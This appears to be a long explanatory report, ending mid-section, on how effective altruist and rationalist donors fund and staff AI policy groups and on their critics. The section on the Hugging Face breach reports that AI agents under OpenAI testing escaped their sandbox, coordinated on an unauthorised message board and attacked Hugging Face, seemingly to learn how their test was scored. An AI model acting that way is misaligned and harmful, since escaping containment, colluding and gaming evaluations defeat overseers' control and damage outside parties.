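# Effective altruism, the rationalist community and AI policy: their influence, their advocacy strategy and their critics

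## The two movements and how their AI advocacy is organised

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began in the late 2000s, whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. The rationalist community grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong. Its members care about clear reasoning, and they were concerned early on about the dangers of advanced AI. People from both movements were among the first to argue that AI could lead to catastrophe, and they now fund, staff or run many of the organisations that press governments to regulate AI, especially in Washington.

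Both movements worry most about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many others who work on AI policy are more concerned with biased algorithms, misinformation, copyright or privacy, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

### How each movement came to AI

EA began with a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. An explainer by the news agency AFP, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in October 2026, describes what followed. Two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit their jobs in 2007 to launch GiveWell, which tries to measure how much good a charity does; earlier evaluators had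 looked mostly at overheads and executive pay. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income.

None of this involved computers, and the movement came to AI by extending its own calculations. A donor who counts lives saved per dollar has no obvious reason to count only people alive today, and longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions, includes future people in the count. On a rough calculation, with about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, before counting anyone who might live in later centuries. Including those people can make a speculative threat a higher priority than malaria. But nobody can measure how far a given grant changes the odds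 of extinction, so the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and the result depends on it in a way that GiveWell's estimates for bed nets do not. Many in the movement accepted the guess, and longtermism "came to play a very central role", as the philosopher Brian Berkey told AFP.

The rationalists came to AI risk more directly. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and his readers encountered that warning alongside his writing on how to reason. The two movements now overlap heavily in membership and ideas. Both tend to think in probabilities and believe that preventing extinction should be one of everyone's top priorities. But EA tells people how to use their income or careers, and has charities, pledges and conferences to help them do it. Rationalism is mostly a way of thinking and a place to argue online, and doesn't require people to give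 anything away.

Neither movement has a head office. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports EA without directing it, and its chief, Zachary Robinson, told AFP in November 2026 that it "would be false to say EA is AI safety". He said AI safety currently gets the most emphasis in the movement, but global health and development has received much more money for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of EA members in which 70% leaned left, 69% were men, 75% were white and the average age was 32. Many members have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could do humanity enormous good or destroy it.

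The term "AI safety" covers much more than the work of the two movements. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses it for the whole effort to prevent and reduce harm from AI systems throughout their life cycle, including technical controls, company procedures and public standards such as the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. Alignment, the problem of keeping a highly capable system's objectives compatible with human values even under adverse conditions, is one part of that effort. An engineer who audits a hospital's diagnostic software works on AI safety in this sense but may never have heard of LessWrong. The distinction matters for claims about the movements' influence, because a safety law may have no link to either of them.

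### The collapse of FTX

EA grew steadily until 2022. Its most famous donor then was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

EA lost one of its biggest backers within days, which presumably made its AI work more dependent on the remaining donors. The damage to its reputation, which nobody disputes, lasted longer. Newspapers that introduced EA to general readers in 2023 did so through the story of a disgraced billionaire, and people who had been involved in the movement began to distance themselves from it. Robinson speaks of several difficult years but says the movement is now "on an up", pointing to attendance at its New York conference in October 2026. Attendance at one conference is weak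 evidence of recovery, and his job gives him a reason to sound optimistic.

The collapse of FTX also made it harder to tell from a group's description of itself whether it had ties to effective altruism. Groups with close ties to the movement now had good reason to drop the label, so its absence from a website proves little.

### Which groups count as linked

A group counts as linked to the movements if people from either one founded it, lead it or provide most of its money. Four things usually settle whether a group is linked: its founders, its main funder, where its staff come from and how it describes itself. The founders and main funder count most. Junior staff count less because AI policy is a small field in which people often change employers, and self-description counts least. Being linked in this sense doesn't indicate whether the groups coordinate, and some groups reject the label.

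The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank that began publishing in September 2023, was funded indirectly with EA money. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that its money came from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA, which had received $2.7 million the year before to study AI governance. That $2.7 million came from the foundation now named Coefficient Giving, the largest in the field.

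The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a separate body despite the similar name, is harder to classify. Its founder, Daniel Colson, was once an active leader in EA and co-directed a project to set up EA student groups at every college, but by 2023 he was trying to distance himself from the movement. His first funders were anonymous donors from technology and finance, so it is not publicly known whether they had ties to EA. AIPI does not describe itself as an EA organisation, and its only known link is through Colson, which anyone who thinks a person can leave a movement will discount. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a third newcomer that year, is also hard to classify. Its co-founder Eric Gastfriend had helped to start Harvard's EA group, but he told Matsakis that he was funding ARI entirely by himself.

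### From donors to campaigns

Most of the traceable money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its staff choose and recommend grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of them. By October 2023 Coefficient Giving had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis. That total includes technical research as well as policy, so the amount spent on influencing governments by then was smaller.

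Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute are also important donors. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute, a campaigning charity he co-founded, has received grants from Coefficient Giving and funds other organisations itself, so adding up every organisation's income would count some money twice.

The money goes first to research bodies and think tanks, in sums that are large by Washington standards. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, lists the main grants. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million from Coefficient Giving ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which together made up almost all its funding. RAND, a much older defence think tank, got $5.5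 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million the next month for biosecurity, both to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. The Center for a New American Security received several smaller grants.

CSET could hardly have opened without this money, whereas RAND depends on it less because it is much older and has many other clients. Both told Politico that funders have no say over their findings, and Coefficient Giving said that it also supports groups that do not share its worry about catastrophe. These organisations train people in policy work as much as they produce reports, and their staff testify to Congress or move into government.

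Fellowships pay the salaries of specialists who work in public offices for a year or two. Donors linked to the two movements did not invent such fellowships. A former House staffer founded TechCongress on the model of a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation medical programme, and it has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices in eleven years, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The conservative Foundation for American Innovation runs an AI policy fellowship for current staff in Congress and the administration.

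Groups that advocate particular rules work more directly with lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which organised the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the "risk of extinction from AI", received $5.2 million from Coefficient Giving in late 2022 and registered its first federal lobbyist in the autumn of 2023. By then, AIPI had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch and planned to lobby formally. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* puts 2025 lobbying spending at $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, $16.5 million for Google and $26 million for Meta, though Google and Meta also lobby on much besides AI.

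Safety advocates turned to election spending late. In early 2026 they set out to raise $50 million for Public First, which the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes as their own super PAC. Its industry rival, Leading the Future, planned to spend up to $125 million.

The most indirect branch pays journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News and covers their salaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Its class grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Coefficient Giving is its largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Tarbell says that it and its donors have no control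 over what fellows write and that it does not select for ideology. When its fellow at NBC News covered a dispute involving the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed the connection. The Examiner counted the topics fellows covered and found many stories on AI's risks. The article doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters, so it can't show whether this reflects their backers or what AI reporters everywhere were writing about in 2025.

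People in these movements distinguish an inside game from an outside game. The inside game seeks change through direct access to officials, experts and company staff. The outside game applies public pressure through protest, mass media, organising and elections. Think tanks and government fellowships are part of the inside game, and super PACs are part of the outside game. Some groups do both. AIPI, for example, made its case to lawmakers in person while publishing opinion polls that Axios and Vox reported. Most of the traceable early funding went to inside work.

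### What US law allows each kind of group to do

Tax and election law strongly influence how these groups divide their work. Types of American non-profit are named after paragraphs of the tax code, which determine how much political activity each type may undertake.

| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for or against bills | Yes, within limits | Yes, without limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Not its function |
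| Supporting or opposing candidates | Never | Yes, if it is not the group's main activity | Yes, without limit, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them |
| Donors may deduct gifts from their tax | Yes | No | No |
| Public learns donors' names | Usually not from the charity itself | Usually not | Yes, through reports to the Federal Election Commission |

For a charity, "lobbying" means only attempts to influence specific legislation, either by putting a view on it to legislators and their staff or by urging the public to do so. A study that sets out the facts on a bill fully enough for readers to judge for themselves does not count, even if it reaches a conclusion. The definition also excludes technical advice that a committee has requested in writing and most conversations with an agency about its regulations. A think tank can therefore do a lot to shape policy without reporting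 any lobbying.

Lobbying generally may not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. Because "substantial" has no precise definition, charities can opt for fixed ceilings instead. They may then spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their yearly spending on charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that and 5% of the rest, with the total allowance capped at $1 million. A charity that spends $5.2 million a year could put about $410,000 into lobbying. At most a quarter of the allowance may go on appeals to the public. Private foundations such as Good Ventures face a tighter rule, since they pay a heavy tax on any grant they earmark for lobbying.

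A donor who wants a law passed therefore has an incentive to fund research and training through charities, where the gift is tax-deductible, and to leave open campaigning to a 501(c)(4) group. The same people may set up one of each if they keep the accounts separate. A 501(c)(4) group may also give to a super PAC, which must report the gift, but the public report usually names the group but not its donors.

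### One grant, followed to a desk in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity that pays AI and biotechnology specialists to work in government and think tanks, is an example of how the network tries to influence policy from the inside. Critics attack it more often than any other part of the network, mainly arguing that people paid by a donor with a stake in the outcome should not help write law.

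The idea for the fellowship came from a hiring problem. Remco Zwetsloot, who had briefly worked at OpenAI as a contractor, was recruiting for CSET in 2019 and kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Employing them was risky, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. He explains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had no charity to run the fellowship through, so Coefficient Giving, already CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate it on trial.

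In January 2022 the foundation recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort, and Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records the same award in the couple's grant database. The money went to the fellows, their host organisations and the cost of running the programme. It works out at about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, all of whom Open Philanthropy named along with their hosts. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other non-profits, including Brookings, Carnegie and CSET. Three went to the executive branch (the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Pentagon's policy office and the health department). Two went to the Senate, one to the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the other to a Commerce subcommittee.

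The first call for applicants to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* listed fit with policy work, some relevant expertise and "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" as criteria. In the comments, staff posting as Technology Policy Fellowship said that one difference from TechCongress was that they were particularly keen on people who shared the funder's long-term focus. The wording was softer for the second cohort, which was open to anyone with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of the technologies the fellowship covered.

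Horizon and Coefficient Giving told Politico in 2023 that they don't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. That is hard to reconcile with the first call for applications, but it is consistent with the current one. Applicants for the 2027 class answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. The criteria in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) include attitude, ability and knowledge of a technology, but not longtermism.

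**Training.** Fellows then spend about ten weeks learning how Washington works, part-time and mostly online so they can keep their jobs. They practise writing memos and hear from people who have worked in policy. For the second cohort, this took seven to ten hours a week, plus two full weekends of sessions, according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. Those bound for Congress that year instead had three weeks of full-time training in Washington under a partner institution.

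**Matching.** Fellows choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon does not assign them to an office. Its staff introduce them to hiring managers, comment on their applications and rehearse interviews with them. The host makes the offer, which is an easy decision because a fellow has technical training and costs the host nothing. In the early rounds, finalists who did not find a host within the time allowed had to leave the programme. All 15 of the first finalists found one, and Horizon still reports a placement rate close to 100%.

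**Pay.** Horizon, rather than the office, pays the fellow during the placement. According to Politico, the legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits cover the salaries of people who work in government. Base pay in 2023 was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for juniors, who are usually recent graduates. For 2027 it is $130,000 and $78,000, and a new senior grade starts at $190,000. Fellows in all three grades also receive $17,000 in place of benefits. Zwetsloot has said that he deliberately keeps pay below what industry offers, to avoid attracting people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

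The host office decides what a Horizon fellow works on. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. Fellows' work varies widely. One early fellow helped to run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks, and another, at the Senate Commerce Committee, worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. But fellows can also work on subjects that interest their funder, and the programme's description of congressional placements included "drafting legislation". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found in Horizon's profiles that two fellows, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had worked on export controls. Many effective altruists favour such controls for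 advanced chips. Senator Heinrich's office told Politico that its fellow always worked under senior aides. On a small staff, however, the fellow may be the only person who understands the technology, which would limit how well senior aides could check the fellow's work.

The placement is meant to lead to a permanent job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service says that over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time posts in policy and government. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and recommends Horizon to them, gave an earlier figure of 100%. Both organisations have a stake in the programme, but hosts do make job offers, and the Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow. According to a Horizon job advertisement, more than 80 people had passed through full-time placements by early 2026, and another 35 were in training or heading for a placement. The Washington Examiner counted nine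 fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, a split that does not suggest a partisan programme.

Horizon became a separate charity in 2022, and its tax returns show what happened to its finances after the trial grant. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reproduces the figures:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.8 million |
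| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | $20.0 million |

Horizon's assets would last nearly four years at its 2024 rate of spending. Its 2022 return reports no lobbying or campaign activity, but this is weak evidence about the fellowship, because Horizon then had two employees and had barely begun to spend.

Horizon's public tax return omits its donors' names, as the law permits, so they have to be found in the donors' own returns. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* draws on those returns and lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Grantable and the Examiner date that gift to 2023, but Horizon cannot have booked it that year, when its total revenue was $4.4 million. It may have booked the gift in 2022, when its revenue was exactly $100,000 more than the gift.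 Another $14 million, or 46%, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let a giver recommend grants while the sponsoring charity appears as the donor. In 2023 the Chronicle of Philanthropy named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from its first patron. According to the returns, that share was at least 39%, and it was higher if any of the $14 million also came from that patron.

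## The charge that a donor network steers AI policy out of public view

Critics on the left and right accuse the donors behind AI safety groups of steering policy out of public view, but disagree about what the donors want. In 2023, academics and government-ethics watchdogs complained that privately paid fellows in Congress were drawing attention away from AI's existing harms and towards harms it might cause in the future. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies have accused the same network of manufacturing panic to bring a successful American industry under its control.

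### Fellows in Congress

Most of the evidence for the left's version comes from Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to prepare AI legislation. Each senator had a Horizon fellow, although Young's worked mainly on biotechnology. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted AI developers to need a licence, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

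Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would push aside problems that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped to write the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress has so little patience for technology that reformers might get "one shot" at AI before lawmakers moved on. If he is right, passing a law about engineered pandemics could leave no chance to pass one about biased hiring software.

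This argument assumes that the two worries compete. A senator alarmed by one danger may become more willing to act on the other, and a spokesman for RAND said that analysts can and should discuss both at once. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether the worries compete. Raji also complained that the loose alliance of groups working on present harms could not match a network with so much money and such uniform views, a complaint that does not depend on whether the worries compete.

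Ethics specialists objected on grounds that would hold even if the fellows were right about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws or brief members of Congress on subjects in which their funder has a stake. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who backs them. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using an arm's-length foundation to pay for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices. The comparison is a fair test of the principle, because many people who admire Horizon would presumably dislike that arrangement. But Stretton went too far in describing the fellows as staffers the AI industry had inserted into Congress. A foundation paid for them. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic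 but pledged to put any returns into his philanthropy.

The clearest case of concealment that Politico found involved a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, rather than a fellow. In April 2023, the month of Coefficient Giving's AI grant to RAND, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not yet final, which is a common reason for discretion. The plan was not much of a secret, since about 40 staffers from both parties had seen it, but voters could not read this proposal to restrict an industry. Politico found no sign that Coefficient Giving had asked for it.

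The conservative Washington Examiner reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. National-security hawks wanted tighter chip controls anyway, so the placement alone is weak evidence that the fellow influenced the bill. The Examiner also found fellows who had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation, and noted that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recruited fellows too.

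### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The attack from the right began with people in or close to the AI industry. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were acting in their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025).

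Sacks soon began calling the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". In November, Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed "propaganda money" for American pessimism about AI. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. This gap is weak evidence that propaganda caused the pessimism, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology their government promotes. To show that donors changed American opinion, Sacks would need to compare attitudes before and after the money arrived, or between people the campaigns reached and people they didn't.

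Estimates of the money can also be misleading. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) repeated the figure as money for shaping the AI debate. But the total includes left-of-centre political causes and general grants to non-profits. By comparison, Coefficient Giving had spent about $330 million on AI risk by October 2023.

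In September 2026 President Trump took up the charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower AI development, and the heads of rival companies had agreed. Trump called the warnings a hoax and wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reproduces another post, in which he predicted, without naming anyone, that people would soon find out whom the doomsayers were really working for.

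A Defense Department account, @DoWCTO, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, Scribner (2026) reported on 15 September in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Two days after Scribner's report, Gold (2026) described a wider effort by the administration to cast effective altruists as the enemy in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz*.

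The following week a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and attributed it, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, to a Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House. Later coverage, including AFP's report in the Khaleej Times, called it a White House memo, which makes it sound more official than it was. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and prefers "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the memo names Amodei as a builder of the EA network, along with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband used to run a philanthropy that funds AI safety. Both Amodeis have said that they are not effective altruists. Hostility to effective altruism extends beyond Trump's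 allies. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

Most of the memo's complaints are about values, and many effective altruists do care about animals and future people. The line about foreigners is aimed at Peter Singer's drowning-child argument, and Singer would accept the description but deny that it is a fault. These complaints are irrelevant to whether donors secretly direct AI policy. Critics of the administration told Forlini that the attack was a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI.

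### From the Hugging Face breach to Amodei's essay

The warnings that angered Trump followed a real security failure. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

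Much of the following account comes from a chronology in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the breach. The same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

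The fullest outside account of the breach came on 26 August from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

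On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Five days later the blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI had drawn.

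Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and eventually cooperating with other countries, including China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within hours.

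### The claim that effective altruists orchestrated it

The Stanford Review describes this sequence as "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its evidence is many personal and financial ties, most of them easy to confirm from public profiles and grant lists. Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an EA conference in 2016. Encode takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an EA student society. Two of the three investigators of the breach had worked for groups that Coefficient Giving funds, and the third, Ajeya Cotra, had worked for Coefficient Giving itself. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who once shared a home with Amodei.

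So most of the groups that handled these events count as linked. But one would expect such ties even if nobody had planned anything. AI safety is a small field with a few large donors, and when AI agents attack a company, METR and Redwood are among the few outside organizations with the skills to investigate. Their staff would have had the same former employers, friends and spouses either way, so a list of connections cannot show whether they were carrying out a plan or just doing their jobs.

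"Premeditated" also fits badly with the Review's own account, which treats the breach as a standalone incident that effective altruists exploited afterwards. There is good evidence that they used it to press for laws they already wanted, as advocates of every kind do after disasters, but that is a much weaker claim than orchestration.

Several of the Review's labels are wrong or doubtful:

- It describes Public First, the pro-regulation campaign group, as primarily funded by Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million, a quarter of the $80 million in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its share may have been larger in April, when Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, gave to an allied political committee.
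- It credits Jaan Tallinn with founding the Future of Life Institute. He was one of several founders, and the Pro-Human AI Coalition lists another, Anthony Aguirre.
- It connects Hedley to Sam Bankman-Fried through $17.9 million that the FTX Future Fund gave to Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director from 2024. FTX had collapsed in 2022.
- It calls Jason Crawford, who founded a institute where Adler worked, an effective altruist. He is much better known for the progress movement, which campaigns for faster technological advance.

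Each of these errors makes the network look more closely connected than it is. The chronology also has problems. The Review dates the disclosure of the breach to 21 July, five days after Hugging Face first announced the attack. It also presents Obernolte's bill as part of the rush after the breach, but the bill it cites is an amended version, which implies that an earlier one existed. It says all 1,200 agents colluded to escape, but METR counted about 700 in the attack. Anthropic does rank among the top contributors to both Lieu and Obernolte, but federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings generally add up donations from a firm's employees and its political committee.

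The evidence about Coxon's thread is much stronger. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Parker Thayer, a researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center, identified them as Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, so he or someone close to him must have told the newspaper in advance. The reposters were probably told too, since they are unlikely to have found an account with no followers that quickly by chance.

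Coxon's own account explains most of this. He told Hindustan Times (*The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*) that he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who later spread his statements. But he seems to have had more help than he admitted. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises an investigation by Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, which found that a communications firm called DEY. had worked on his media appearances. Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. When a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered, "Not at all." If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was at best misleading. The firm's clients have included Eliezer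 Yudkowsky, but also Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who is one of effective altruism's harshest critics, so hiring it does not tie anyone to the movement.

Other writers have traced the funding. Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports Thayer's finding that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, awarded Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, which defends Sacks, says that Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025. It adds that Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, but concedes that no document shows him directing a post.

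*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) portrays Coxon as a long-time doomer who entered the industry and then chose his moment to go public with his network's help. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Coxon did mix with London's rationalists after university. But a former OpenAI colleague described him to the Hindustan Times as a "normal researcher" on safety, and a friend recalled failing to talk him out of pretraining work because it might be dangerous. An activist sent into the labs would presumably have been easier to persuade. Coxon also left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, and that financial loss makes a publicity stunt seem less likely.

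Most likely, Coxon planned a press launch with help from safety advocates, who first promoted his thread. They could not have produced its audience. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that if a campaign could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. The launch also does not connect the resignation to the letter in July or the essay four days later. Altman and Musk compete with Amodei, and commercial interest or alarm about the breach explains their support more easily than loyalty to a movement neither of them leads.

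A few kinds of evidence would change this judgement, but the published allegations include none of them. Messages from before 8 September in which Coxon or his advisers discussed timing with Amodei's office or the organisers of the letter would show coordination directly. A contract could show who paid DEY. and when its work began, and grant agreements could show whether a donor had paid for the letter or the media tour. A draft of Amodei's essay that discussed the resignation before it happened would be especially damaging.

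### Humans First and Irreplaceable

Astroturfing means presenting a funded, centrally organised campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. The organisers must hide their role for the term to apply. A rich founder is not enough, since many real movements have had one.

Humans First, which campaigns against the power of big AI companies, began inside an established safety group. Oliver Zhang, managing director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and his colleague Arunim Agarwal incorporated it in California in January 2026. They had been talking since the previous summer with Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* also reports that CAIS staff asked around for someone to lead the campaign's conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs another AI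 safety group, suggested Amy Kremer, a Trump activist who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the campaign's left-wing half.

In March, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel made the astroturfing allegation in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He pointed out that Humans First's website did not mention Zhang and Agarwal, and that its early Instagram account showed almost only staff of EA-aligned organisations. Sacks shared the article in a post that drew more than 21 million views, and Musk called it "troubling".

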